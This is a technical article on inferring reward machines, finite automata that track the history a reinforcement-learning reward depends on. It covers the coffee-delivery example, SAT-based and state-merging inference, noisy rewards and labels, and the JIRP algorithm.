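# Inferring a Task's Memory from Rewards and Demonstrations: Learning Reward Machines

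## Reward machines and the memory a task needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward it receives after each action. Most of its methods assume that the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action. In many everyday tasks, however, the reward also depends on earlier events. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. Its current state records the part of the past that matters for the reward. Designers first wrote these machines by hand. Since 2019, researchers have also developed ways to infer them from data, for tasks where nobody can list in advance which past events matter.

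The standard example is coffee delivery. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) sets it in a simulated building, a grid with coffee in some cells and an office in another. The agent moves one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office after fetching coffee, and 0 otherwise.

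*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through one successful coffee delivery on a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and walks down through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The last step earns a reward of 1. If the agent instead skipped the coffee and walked straight down from (4,6), its last step would be the same, from (4,5) to (4,4), but would earn 0. A rule based only on the agent's position and move therefore can't produce both rewards.

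Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that a designer can always add to the description of the present until it holds enough history, but that it is often hard to craft by hand a description with the right amount. They proposed writing the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and in what order, and letting an algorithm build the enriched description, though someone still has to know the formula.

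### Definitions

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

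The Markov assumption is that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the reward more generally, as a function of the whole history of states and actions. The reward is Markovian if any two histories that end in the same transition (s, a, s′) earn the same reward at that point. The coffee task has a non-Markovian reward because the two walks to the office end in the same transition but earn different rewards.

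A reward machine takes events as input rather than raw states. Events are facts such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The labelling function L assigns each transition a label L(s, a, s′), which is the set of events true at that step. Some authors label states instead, which changes little. The coffee task needs only two events, *coffee* and *office*, and on most steps the label is the empty set {}.

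With P as the set of possible events, a reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of nodes, the word that Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, use for the machine's internal states, to keep them apart from the states of the environment;
- an initial node u₀;
- a transition function δ, which takes the current node and a label and returns the next node;
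- an output function ρ, which takes the current node and a label and returns a reward.

δ maps U × 2^P to U, and ρ maps U × 2^P to the real numbers, where 2^P is the set of all possible labels. Some versions output a reward function at each node instead of a number.

### The coffee machine, step by step

Two nodes are enough for the coffee task. Node u₀ means "no coffee yet" and node u₁ means "coffee in hand". At u₀, the label {coffee} moves the machine to u₁, and every other label, including {office}, leaves it at u₀. All of these transitions give reward 0. At u₁, the label {office} gives reward 1 and returns the machine to u₀, since the coffee is gone (in many versions the episode ends there). Every other label leaves it at u₁ with reward 0. Published versions often add decorations that the agent must not step on, and these require more nodes.

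Counting the starting cell, the successful walk has the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The machine stays at u₀ on the first label, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there for the next two, and outputs 1 on the last. The walk without coffee has the labels {}, {}, {office}, so the machine stays at u₀ throughout and outputs 0.

The agent's state can include the node u along with the environment state s. The pair (s, u) is called the product state. The final move looked identical in the two walks, but it starts from ((4,5), u₁) in the first and ((4,5), u₀) in the second, so a single rule can give it a reward of 1 in the first walk and 0 in the second.

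The same argument covers any reward machine. When the agent takes action a in product state (s, u) and arrives at s′, the reward is ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the next node is δ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Anything that happened before s can affect the reward only through u, which is now part of the state, so the reward is Markovian over S × U. The transitions are Markovian too, because the probability of reaching (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the node that δ returns, and 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add that any policy for this enlarged process earns the same expected discounted reward in the original task, so an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal in the original task.

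The reward machine enlarges the state space only modestly. The 12 by 9 grid has at most 108 positions and therefore at most 216 product states. If the agent stored its entire history instead, there would be over a million possible action sequences after ten moves.

Ordinary learning algorithms then apply without change. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward for taking each action in each product state. After every step, it moves that estimate slightly towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a table of estimates and a suitable learning rate, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every product state.

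A reward machine's finite set of nodes limits what it can record. A Markovian reward needs only one node, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observe, and a history-dependent reward fits a reward machine if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can distinguish the histories that matter. A machine that rewards every tenth coffee needs ten nodes, but no reward machine can give a reward equal to the number of coffees the agent has ever fetched, because that requires unbounded counting. The machine also outputs a fixed number for each node and label, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes most earlier methods for inferring machines as fragile when the rewards are noisy.

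### What a learner has and what it lacks

If the designer can describe the task, there may be little to infer. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in natural language. Cases where the structure is implicit are harder. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop at all on priority roads. The car receives a reward of 1 at the end of the trip if it reached its destination lawfully and 0 otherwise. The correct machine has four nodes, for travelling on a priority road, travelling on an ordinary road, standing at an intersection, and having broken the rules. A learner has to infer from the final reward that a stop many steps earlier determined it.

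Evidence about an unknown machine comes in a few forms. A reward trace is a recorded sequence of labels with the reward received at each step. The successful coffee walk gives the labels {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} with the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. (The starting cell's label drops out because no action led to it.)

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, without rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that the expert is optimising. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with plain imitation, which only replicates the observed behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so the answer is rarely unique. Standard versions of the problem look for a Markovian reward and can treat the demonstration as a loose collection of state-action pairs.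 These pairs are not enough for a reward machine, because the same cell may call for different actions before and after the expert gets the coffee. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) therefore attach to each pair the sequence of labels that the expert had seen by then.

The remaining kind of evidence is answers to queries. In the classic scheme, which *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) applies to rewards, the learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks what the unknown machine outputs for a chosen sequence of labels. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct, and if not, the teacher returns a sequence on which the machine fails. Dana Angluin, who devised the scheme, proved that the number of questions grows only polynomially with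 the size of the smallest correct machine. Few real settings have a teacher who can confirm that a whole machine is correct, so in practice learners often test the proposed machine on a finite set of sequences instead.

The learner may lack the machine, the rewards or the labels. Without correct labels, there may be no reward machine that encodes the reward. If the coffee detector is broken and never fires, a delivery and an equally long walk that avoids the coffee machine produce the same labels. The delivery earns 1 and the walk earns 0, and no deterministic machine can output both. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) constructs a similar case from a mistaken estimate of the labels. Parac and colleagues therefore treat detections as uncertain evidence. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) begins with a task stated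 in temporal logic and learns the labelling function from observed states and rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) start with the least information so far. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, they infer nodes and labels together from the expert's policy over raw states, without any rewards.

| Evidence | Machine | Rewards | Labels | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
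| Stored reward traces | unknown | recorded | known | Fit a machine that reproduces the rewards |
| Reward traces gathered while acting | unknown | observed | known | Improve the machine and the policy together |
| Demonstrations | unknown | unknown | known | Find which histories change the expert's behaviour, then the rewards |
| Answers to queries | unknown | available on request | known | Pick questions that eliminate wrong machines |
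| States and rewards | known | observed | unknown | Learn to detect the events |
| Expert's policy over raw states | unknown | unknown | unknown | Recover events and machine together |

### Missing and spurious memory

An inferred machine can go wrong in two opposite ways. The first is missing memory, where the machine fails to distinguish between histories that the task or the environment requires it to tell apart. Suppose that in the building where the data was recorded, the only corridor to the office runs past the coffee machine, and each run ends on arrival at the office. Every recorded visit to the office then follows a visit to the coffee machine. A reward machine with a single node that gives a reward of 1 for {office} reproduces all the recorded rewards, but an agent trained on it in a building with a second entrance will enter the office without coffee and receive no reward from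 the true task.

Spurious memory is a distinction that the machine makes but the task does not require. Suppose that in every successful run the agent also passed the mail room between the coffee machine and the office. A three-node machine that gives reward only for visiting the coffee machine, the mail room and the office in that order fits those runs, and an agent trained on it will keep making a needless detour. Searching for the smallest machine that fits the data would remove the extra node, but it would also select the one-node machine in the building with a single corridor. Size also does not always distinguish the right machine from a wrong one. If every recorded run visits either both the coffee machine and the mail room before the office or neither of them, a two-node machine that tracks mail fits as well as one that tracks coffee, even though it remembers mail unnecessarily and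 fails to remember coffee.

In the coffee task the agent always knows its position, so it needs memory only to predict the reward. An agent that sees less of its surroundings may also need memory to predict what its own actions will do. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that perceives only which area it is in. It must pick up a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere to earn its reward. Two nodes, for "toilet not yet reached" and "toilet reached", are enough to predict every reward correctly. But moving up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room only if it has the key, and the two nodes don't record that, so the agent cannot tell whether the move will work.

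Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem in a simpler setting in *Learning Reward Machines*. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. Because eating a cookie counts as an event, a machine with one node is enough to predict the reward. But the agent sees only the room it is in, so it needs to remember whether there is a cookie and which room it has already found empty if it is to search sensibly. One node can't store any of this, so a machine can predict the recorded rewards perfectly and still be nearly useless as a memory.

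Good performance can also hide missing memory. Topper and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the expert must reach a charging station without touching lava and, if it gets wet, must dry itself on a towel before recharging. The machine they inferred from demonstrations rewards recharging even when the agent is wet. The noisy expert had seldom shown what being wet changes, so the data contained little evidence about it. An agent trained on the faulty machine still averaged a reward of 1.0, the same as the expert, because the best route on that grid never touches water. On a coffee task with decorations, the same method recovered the correct machine from behaviour alone, although Topper and colleagues had supplied the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance.

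## Fitting a reward machine to recorded rewards

The simplest evidence is a fixed collection of reward traces. The designer chooses which events the traces record, and an algorithm searches for a reward machine that reproduces every reward in them.

### Choosing the events

The events must record enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that Parac and colleagues state. Leaving *coffee* off the list of events has the same effect as the broken coffee detector described earlier. In the traces below, o is a step that reaches the office, n is a step with no listed event, and the rewards follow the arrow. The successful delivery becomes nnno → 0001, and an equally long walk without coffee becomes nnno → 0000. No deterministic machine fits both, however many nodes it has, because the same events have different rewards.

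So a quick test before any search is to look for two traces with the same labels but different rewards up to some step. Such a contradiction means that an event is missing, a label is wrong or the reward is random. Passing the test doesn't rule these problems out. For example, the direct walk to the office, no → 00, does not contradict nnno → 0001, and a three-node machine that counts steps reproduces both. The missing event causes a contradiction only once somebody records a long walk without coffee.

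Recording every event that might matter also increases the number of transitions to learn. With k yes/no events there are up to 2^k labels, and the machine needs a transition for each label at each node. Four nodes and ten events require 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 transitions, most of which may never be tested. The office grid has eight events in its fuller versions (coffee, mail, office, decorations and four marked locations), which allow 256 labels. If no two objects share a cell, only nine of those labels occur, and the traces don't determine the transitions for the rest. Parac and colleagues reduce the problem by writing transitions as logical conditions and preferring machines with short conditions. The condition "coffee, but no office and no decoration" covers 32 of the 256 labels.

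A language model can propose the events. *RM-VLM* prompts the model for events that the task description refers to directly. The prompt excludes counts of events, which the nodes can track, and preconditions. Leaving out preconditions keeps the list short, but it could drop *key* from a task described only as visiting a locked room, and the agent may need to remember whether it has the key to know whether the door will open.

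If nobody can name any events, each raw transition can serve as its own label, as Corazza, Gavran and Neider point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. On the 12 by 9 grid with four actions, this gives 432 labels. Hyde and Santos (2024) use raw transitions as labels in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* and search them for the few at which the node must change.

Some methods also shorten the traces before fitting by deleting empty labels and then collapsing runs of identical labels into one. This is harmless in the coffee task, but not in the self-driving task of Xu and colleagues, where the car must stop at an intersection for exactly one time unit. After shortening, a lawful stop and an overlong one would leave the same trace.

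### What each trace rules out

A machine is consistent with a set of traces if, given the labels of each trace, it outputs exactly the recorded rewards. Consistency alone is too weak a goal, because a machine with a separate node for every recorded label sequence is consistent but only stores the data and doesn't predict rewards for new sequences. A consistent machine is minimal if no consistent machine has fewer nodes.

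The coffee task is small enough to work through by hand. Let c stand for reaching the coffee machine, and suppose the reward machine has two nodes, u₀ and u₁, and starts at u₀. Each node has one transition for each of the labels c, o and n, which makes six transitions in total. Each transition can lead to either node, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible transition structures. A structure remains a candidate as long as some choice of outputs makes it fit every trace so far.

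The trace o → 0 sets the output for o at u₀ to 0 but eliminates no structures. The trace co → 01 requires o to output 1 after a coffee. The machine can't be at u₀ then, because o outputs 0 there, so c must lead from u₀ to u₁. This halves the number of structures. The same reasoning applies to the remaining traces.

| Trace added | What it establishes | Structures left |
|---|---|---|
| o → 0 | Office at u₀ gives 0 | 64 |
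| co → 01 | c leads from u₀ to u₁; office at u₁ gives 1 | 32 |
| no → 00 | n stays at u₀ | 16 |
| cno → 001 | n stays at u₁ | 8 |
| oo → 00 | o stays at u₀ | 4 |
| cco → 001 | c stays at u₁ | 2 |

One node is not enough, because the label o has both reward 0 and reward 1 in the first two traces. But these two traces don't show that coffee matters. A machine that moves to u₁ on its first step, whatever the label, and stays there also fits them. It rewards any visit to the office from the second step onwards. The trace no → 00 rules it out.

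After all six traces, only the state that o leads to from u₁ is still undetermined. If the episode ends at the delivery, no trace continues past that point, so no amount of data can determine this state, and it makes no difference to the agent. It matters if the designer later lets episodes continue after the delivery. One of the two remaining machines then requires a fresh coffee for each reward, while the other gives a reward for every further visit to the office. The trace coo → 010 would rule out the second machine.

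The smallest reward machine that fits the recorded rewards can be too small if the agent has explored too narrowly. Hyde and Santos tested their method on a task where the agent must collect both coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office. The true machine has four nodes, but the machines they inferred averaged about 3.2 over ten trials. In some trials the agent had settled on one order and rarely tried the other, so a smaller machine was enough to fit the rewards it recorded.

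### Why the search is hard

With k nodes and m labels, there are k^(km) possible transition structures. Four nodes and three labels give about 17 million. Ten yes/no events make 1,024 labels, and with four nodes the number of structures then has more than 2,400 digits.

An algorithm need not try every possible machine, but the problem is still hard. Xu and colleagues consider the question of whether, given a set of traces and a number k, there is a consistent machine with at most k nodes. They show that this question is NP-complete, using a 1978 theorem by E. Mark Gold about automata that accept or reject sequences. A proposed machine is easy to check by running it on every trace, but no known algorithm always answers the question in polynomial time. Such an algorithm could also be used to solve in polynomial time every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

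The algorithm must assign each recorded prefix (the labels read up to some point in a trace) to a node. Two prefixes conflict if the same labels earn different rewards after one than after the other. Conflicting prefixes need different nodes, much as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. If two prefixes share a node, adding the same label to both must also lead to a shared node. One assignment can therefore force others far away in the data, and a bad choice may cause problems only much later.

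### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a logical formula in true/false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. For a given k, Xu and colleagues build a formula that can be made true exactly when some k-node machine fits the traces. They start at k = 1 and add a node until the solver finds a solution. The resulting machine is minimal because the solver has ruled out every smaller size.

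Corazza and colleagues spell out a version of the formula. It has three kinds of variable:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ moves the machine from node p to node q;
- x(λ, v) is true if the machine is at node v after reading the prefix λ;
- o(v, ℓ) is the reward that the machine outputs at node v for label ℓ.

Four constraints connect them. The machine starts at its initial node. Each pair of node and label has exactly one next node. If the machine is at p after λ, and ℓ leads from p to q, then it is at q after λ followed by ℓ. Finally, if a trace records reward r for label ℓ after prefix λ, and the machine is at v after λ, then o(v, ℓ) must equal r. Since the outputs are numbers, Corazza and colleagues use a solver that also handles arithmetic.

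The six coffee traces contain eleven distinct prefixes, counting the empty one. For k = 2, the formula therefore has 12 variables for transitions, 22 for positions and 6 for outputs. The solver finds no solution at k = 1 and returns one of the two surviving structures at k = 2. Its answer does not show that the other exists. To check for another structure, a practitioner can add a constraint that forbids the first answer and run the solver again.

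The formula grows with the data. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) studies the related problem for automata that only accept or reject, and reports on the order of C²|V| clauses, where C is the number of nodes and |V| is the number of prefixes. Ten nodes and 10,000 prefixes give roughly a million clauses.

Three refinements can speed up the search. If the data contain a set of prefixes that all conflict with one another, the machine needs at least one node for each, so the search can start at that size. In the coffee traces, the empty prefix and c conflict, so the search can skip k = 1. The second refinement is to fix the numbering of the nodes, because a ten-node machine has 9! = 362,880 equivalent numberings even once the initial node is fixed, and a solver may waste time on them. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata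 from Examples* (2025) shrinks the data first by replacing the tree of prefixes with a much smaller automaton that represents the same examples. In the coffee data, combining prefixes with identical recorded futures merges the eleven prefixes into five groups.

The search also needs an upper limit on k, as *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* notes. If the traces contradict each other, every k fails, and without a limit the search would never stop.

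Integer programming, an alternative to SAT, finds whole-number values that satisfy linear constraints and minimize some total. Hyde and Santos use K² yes/no variables for each recorded step, one for each pair of nodes that the machine might occupy before and after it. They start with K = 2 nodes and raise K when no solution exists. Among the machines of the smallest workable size, their program picks one with the fewest transitions between different nodes. In the office grid, the solver needed about 0.1 seconds in total for the coffee task, but 12,000 seconds for a patrol of four locations in order. The patrol task used only about 44 traces, because they kept only traces that contradicted the current machine.

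Hyde and Santos's experiments also show that the timing of rewards affects how hard the search is. In a simulated breakfast task, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, with a reward or penalty at each stage. Fitting a machine took about 4 seconds and 6 traces. When they gave only the total reward on leaving, it took about 1,100 seconds and 22 traces. With washing up added to the task, fitting took about 154 seconds with intermediate rewards. With only the total, it ran for more than 100,000 seconds without reaching a stable solution. Each intermediate reward separates histories early, which leaves less to infer from the final one, so it helps to log partial rewards where possible.

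### Merging nodes

Xu and colleagues report that the SAT search does not scale to large problems, and offer state merging as a faster substitute. The algorithm starts with a prefix tree, a reward machine with one node for every recorded prefix. The tree reproduces all the traces but has no output for any other sequence. The algorithm then merges pairs of nodes, which makes the machine smaller and extends its predictions to new sequences. If two merged nodes each have a transition for the same label, the nodes those transitions lead to must also merge. If these merges produce two different rewards for the same node and label, the algorithm undoes them all and tries another pair. The running time is polynomial in the size of the data.

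The six coffee traces give a tree of eleven nodes. Suppose the algorithm takes shorter prefixes first, breaking ties alphabetically, and tries to merge each with the start before trying any other node. The prefix c stays separate because the office earns 1 after c but 0 at the start. The prefixes n and o merge with the start. The prefixes cc and cn conflict with the start but merge with c. The data leave open only where to merge co, the point just after a delivery. No trace continues from there, so co is compatible with both nodes, and it merges with the start because the algorithm tries the start first. The result is the two-node coffee machine.

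The method is greedy and never undoes a merge it has accepted, so it can produce the wrong machine. For example, the two-node reward machine for the coffee task fits the four traces o → 0, cno → 001, nno → 000 and nnno → 0000. Every two-node machine that fits them moves to its second node on the first coffee and stays there while nothing happens, so the SAT search would get this part right. State merging, in the same order as before, starts with c. No trace goes straight from the coffee machine to the office, so nothing prevents c from merging with the start. The machine then ignores coffee and can fit the single reward only by counting idle steps. It ends up with three nodes and gives a reward for reaching the office after one idle step, or four, or seven, and so on. Its memory of coffee is missing, and its memory of idle steps is spurious. Adding the trace co → 01 would have blocked the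 first merge.

State merging can also be combined with the SAT search. It returns a machine consistent with the recorded rewards, so the size of that machine is an upper limit for the search. If the machine has k nodes and the solver proves that k − 1 are too few, the machine is minimal.

### DB-RPNI

In August 2025, Wu and colleagues published DB-RPNI, a state-merging algorithm designed for agents that see only part of their surroundings. They use it to fit both reward machines and a second kind of machine that predicts what the agent will observe next. DB-RPNI is a variant of RPNI, a classic 1992 algorithm that Xu and colleagues had also adapted.

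In these reward machines, the reward depends on the node, the current observation and the action. The algorithm therefore splits each recorded step into two inputs. The first is the observation and action together, for which the machine outputs a reward and stays at the same node. The second is the label, which changes the node without producing an output. Only labels create branches in the prefix tree, so two histories with the same labels share a node in the tree even if the agent took different actions.

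The merging works as follows:

1. Mark the root of the tree red and its children blue. Red nodes are settled parts of the machine, and blue nodes are candidates for merging.
2. Take a blue node and compare it with each red node in turn. Two nodes are locally compatible if they have the same reward for every observation-action pair recorded at both.
3. Merge the blue node with the first red node for which this merge and all the merges it forces are compatible.
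4. If no red node qualifies, turn the blue node red.
5. Mark any new children of red nodes blue, and repeat until no blue nodes remain.

Wu and colleagues prove that DB-RPNI returns the smallest correct machine if the data are structure complete. This means that the traces must visit every node and use every transition of the true machine. In addition, whenever two recorded histories lead to different nodes of the true machine, the data must contain direct evidence of the difference: different rewards for the same observation and action. The four-trace example above lacks such evidence for the histories before and after the first coffee.

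This last requirement is demanding, and nobody can verify it from the data alone, because it refers to the nodes of the unknown machine. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, since the algorithm succeeds whenever the data contain enough evidence to block the wrong merges it tries.

Completeness also affects the running time. Let T be the number of nodes in the prefix tree, |U| the number of nodes in the true machine, |L| the number of labels, and F the largest number of observation-action pairs recorded at any one node of the tree. The running time grows at most in proportion to |U| · |L| · T · F if the data is structure-complete, and at most in proportion to T³ · F in general. For a tree of 10,000 nodes, a four-node machine and ten labels, these expressions equal 400,000 · F and a trillion · F.

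Wu and colleagues compared the running time of DB-RPNI with that of Hyde and Santos's integer program and a method by Abate and colleagues based on hidden Markov models. The hidden Markov method treats the node as an unobserved variable and estimates how it changes. An agent acting at random collected the traces on three grids, with tasks of three, four and five phases.

| Grid | Traces | Average steps per trace | DB-RPNI | Hidden Markov model | Integer program |
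|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

DB-RPNI was about 1,400 times as fast as the integer program on the middle grid, but the comparison favours it in some respects. Hyde and Santos built their program for the harder problem of working without events or labels, and they ran it on at most a few dozen traces in their own experiments. The 4 × 4 data contain about 62,000 steps, so with four nodes the program would need close to a million yes/no variables before any simplification. Wu and colleagues did not time a SAT search or the earlier state-merging method of Xu and colleagues. Their results are good evidence that merging can handle far more data than the two rival methods they tested, but they don't show how much of the gain comes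 from the new features of DB-RPNI.

The algorithm also assumes a deterministic environment. It relies on high-quality traces, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because a single wrong reward can block a correct merge.

### Random rewards and unreliable labels

Exact matching fails when rewards are noisy. If the same sequence of labels occurs twice with slightly different rewards, no machine is consistent with both. If no sequence recurs, a consistent machine exists but has to reproduce the noise. Each node has one output for the label o, so a machine needs at least fifty nodes to reproduce fifty different rewards for deliveries. Corazza and colleagues observed this problem in a simulated mining task, where an agent fetches equipment, digs up ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. The exact-matching method of Xu and colleagues inferred larger and larger machines until it timed out. When prices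 were fixed, it did as well as the alternatives.

Their remedy is the stochastic reward machine, which outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The designer supplies a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from its mean, and the last constraint in the formula changes from o(v, ℓ) = r to |o(v, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε. After finding a machine, the algorithm re-estimates each mean from the recorded rewards. In the mining task, this algorithm reached the optimal policy faster than a simpler method that replayed each troublesome trace 20 times and averaged the results. In a farming task, where the same trace rarely occurred twice, the simpler method got stuck waiting for repeats.

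The noise bound ε has to be reasonably tight. In the coffee task, if ε were 0.5, a single node that outputs 0.5 at the office would fit both the reward of 0 and the reward of 1, and the machine would no longer record whether the agent has coffee. Corazza and colleagues therefore assume that the noise is never large enough to hide a difference between two mean rewards.

Randomness can also affect which node the reward machine moves to. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, imagine a coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time, which the office rejects. In their probabilistic reward machine, the label for coffee leads to a "good coffee" node with probability 0.9 and a "weak coffee" node with probability 0.1, and each node has a fixed reward for delivery.

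Velasquez and colleagues decide whether two histories differ by comparing how often each reward follows them. With N observations of one history and N′ of the other, they treat the two as different if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′), where a smaller α raises the threshold. At α = 0.05, telling a 90% success rate from a 100% one takes about 740 observations of each history. Their own test needs more because they make α shrink as the data grow.

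Unreliable labels cause similar trouble. In one example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has reached coffee is therefore only about 65%. They turn each uncertain trace into several possible ones and give each a penalty for being left unexplained. Their algorithm then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of its complexity and the penalties for the traces it doesn't explain.

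This rules out the usual strategy of adding nodes until everything fits, because the search could treat traces that a small machine can't explain as noise and stop too early. Parac and colleagues instead allow up to ten nodes from the start. Their method solved the coffee task even with a sensor accuracy of 80%, while a learner that assumed the labels were correct did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. When the task was to visit locations in a fixed order, performance at 80% accuracy was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because the chance of recording a successful run without a labelling error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

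## Learning the machine and the policy together

An agent that learns by trial and error starts with no traces and has to collect its own, which makes the problem circular. The current reward machine serves as the agent's memory and so shapes its policy. The policy determines which traces the agent records, and those traces determine the next machine. If the machine does not track whether the agent has coffee, the agent has no particular reason to visit the office both with and without it, although only such a pair of walks can show that coffee matters. Parac and colleagues point out that even a correct machine narrows the data, because an agent that exploits it records mostly near-optimal walks.

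Several groups published the same basic solution between 2019 and 2021. The agent acts according to a provisional reward machine and replaces the machine when an observed outcome contradicts it.

### The JIRP algorithm

Xu and colleagues call their version JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. It starts with an arbitrary reward machine (the hypothesis), an empty store of traces and one table of Q-values for each node. Each episode then runs as follows:

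1. At environment state s and node u, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value q(s, u, a). With a small probability ε, it takes a random action instead.
2. The agent observes the next state, the label and the reward. The hypothesis gives the next node, and Q-learning updates q(s, u, a) with the observed reward.
3. The same move also updates the tables of all the other nodes. For each node v, the algorithm looks up the reward and next node that the hypothesis gives for this label at v, and updates q(s, v, a) as if the agent had been there.
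4. After the episode, the algorithm runs the recorded labels through the hypothesis and compares the predicted rewards with the observed ones. If they all agree, the hypothesis stays.
5. If any reward differs, the trace is a counterexample. The algorithm stores it, fits a new minimal machine to all the stored counterexamples by SAT search, and resets the Q-values.

Step 3 comes from earlier work by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which assumed the machine was known in advance. This step is the main reason a good machine speeds up learning. Suppose an agent enters the office without coffee and receives a reward of 0. With the correct machine, the same move also updates the table for "coffee in hand", where it would have earned 1. So when the agent first picks up coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

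Besides state merging, Xu and colleagues let the algorithm collect counterexamples for a fixed number of episodes before refitting the machine, which saves computation. They also let it keep some Q-values after refitting. Two nodes in successive machines are equivalent if they output the same rewards for every possible sequence of later labels. Equivalent nodes have the same optimal Q-values, so the algorithm copies the old node's table to the new one. This keeps few Q-values when an early hypothesis is badly wrong, since a single different reward on any later label sequence breaks the equivalence.

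### A run on the coffee task

Suppose the first hypothesis has one node and predicts 0 for every label. As before, c, o and n stand for coffee, office and an empty step. The agent sometimes reaches the office without coffee and produces the trace no → 00. This agrees with the hypothesis, so JIRP doesn't store it. Eventually the agent happens to deliver coffee and produces cnno → 0001, which JIRP stores because it contradicts the hypothesis. The smallest machine that fits this single stored trace has one node and gives a reward for every visit to the office. The next visit without coffee contradicts this machine, so JIRP stores no → 00 as well.

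No one-node machine fits both traces. Some of the two-node machines that fit them track coffee. The others switch nodes on every empty step and give a reward for reaching the office after an even number of empty steps. They fit because `cnno` contains two empty steps and `no` contains one. If the solver returns one of these, many episodes can pass before a trace contradicts it. On this grid, any walk from the starting cell (4,6) to the office at (4,4) takes an even number of moves unless the agent bumps into a wall. The first arrival without coffee therefore comes after an odd number of empty steps, and the machine correctly predicts 0. A walk that wastes one move against a wall, such as `nnnno` → 00000, contradicts the machine. Every two-node machine that fits all three traces moves to its second node on coffee and stays there on empty steps.

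### When JIRP converges

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows, under two conditions. Each refit must return a minimal machine, and each episode must last at least 2^(|S|+1) · (|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| is the number of nodes in the true machine. The proof has five steps:

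- The agent always has some chance of taking a random action, so every walk that the environment permits, up to the length of an episode, eventually occurs.
- Each new hypothesis fits every stored counterexample, including the one that refuted the hypothesis before it. No hypothesis can therefore return.
- The true machine also fits every counterexample, so a minimal hypothesis never has more nodes than the true machine. Only finitely many such machines exist, and the refits must eventually stop. With three labels and rewards of 0 and 1, there are 8 one-node machines and 4,096 two-node machines.
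- The last hypothesis agrees with the true machine on every label sequence that the environment permits. Otherwise some walk within the episode length would show a difference, and the agent would eventually take it.
- From then on, Q-learning faces a fixed set of product states with a Markovian reward, where it converges.

For the 12 by 9 grid and a two-node machine, the required episode length is about 2 × 10³³ steps. It grows exponentially with the number of cells because the proof tracks the set of all cells the agent could occupy given the labels so far. A simpler argument gives a usable number by tracking the agent's cell, the true machine's node and the hypothesis's node together. If the two machines ever disagree, the shortest walk to a disagreement never repeats a combination of these three, because cutting out the loop between repeats would make the walk shorter. It therefore takes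 at most |S| · |U|² steps, which is 108 × 2 × 2 = 432 for the coffee task.

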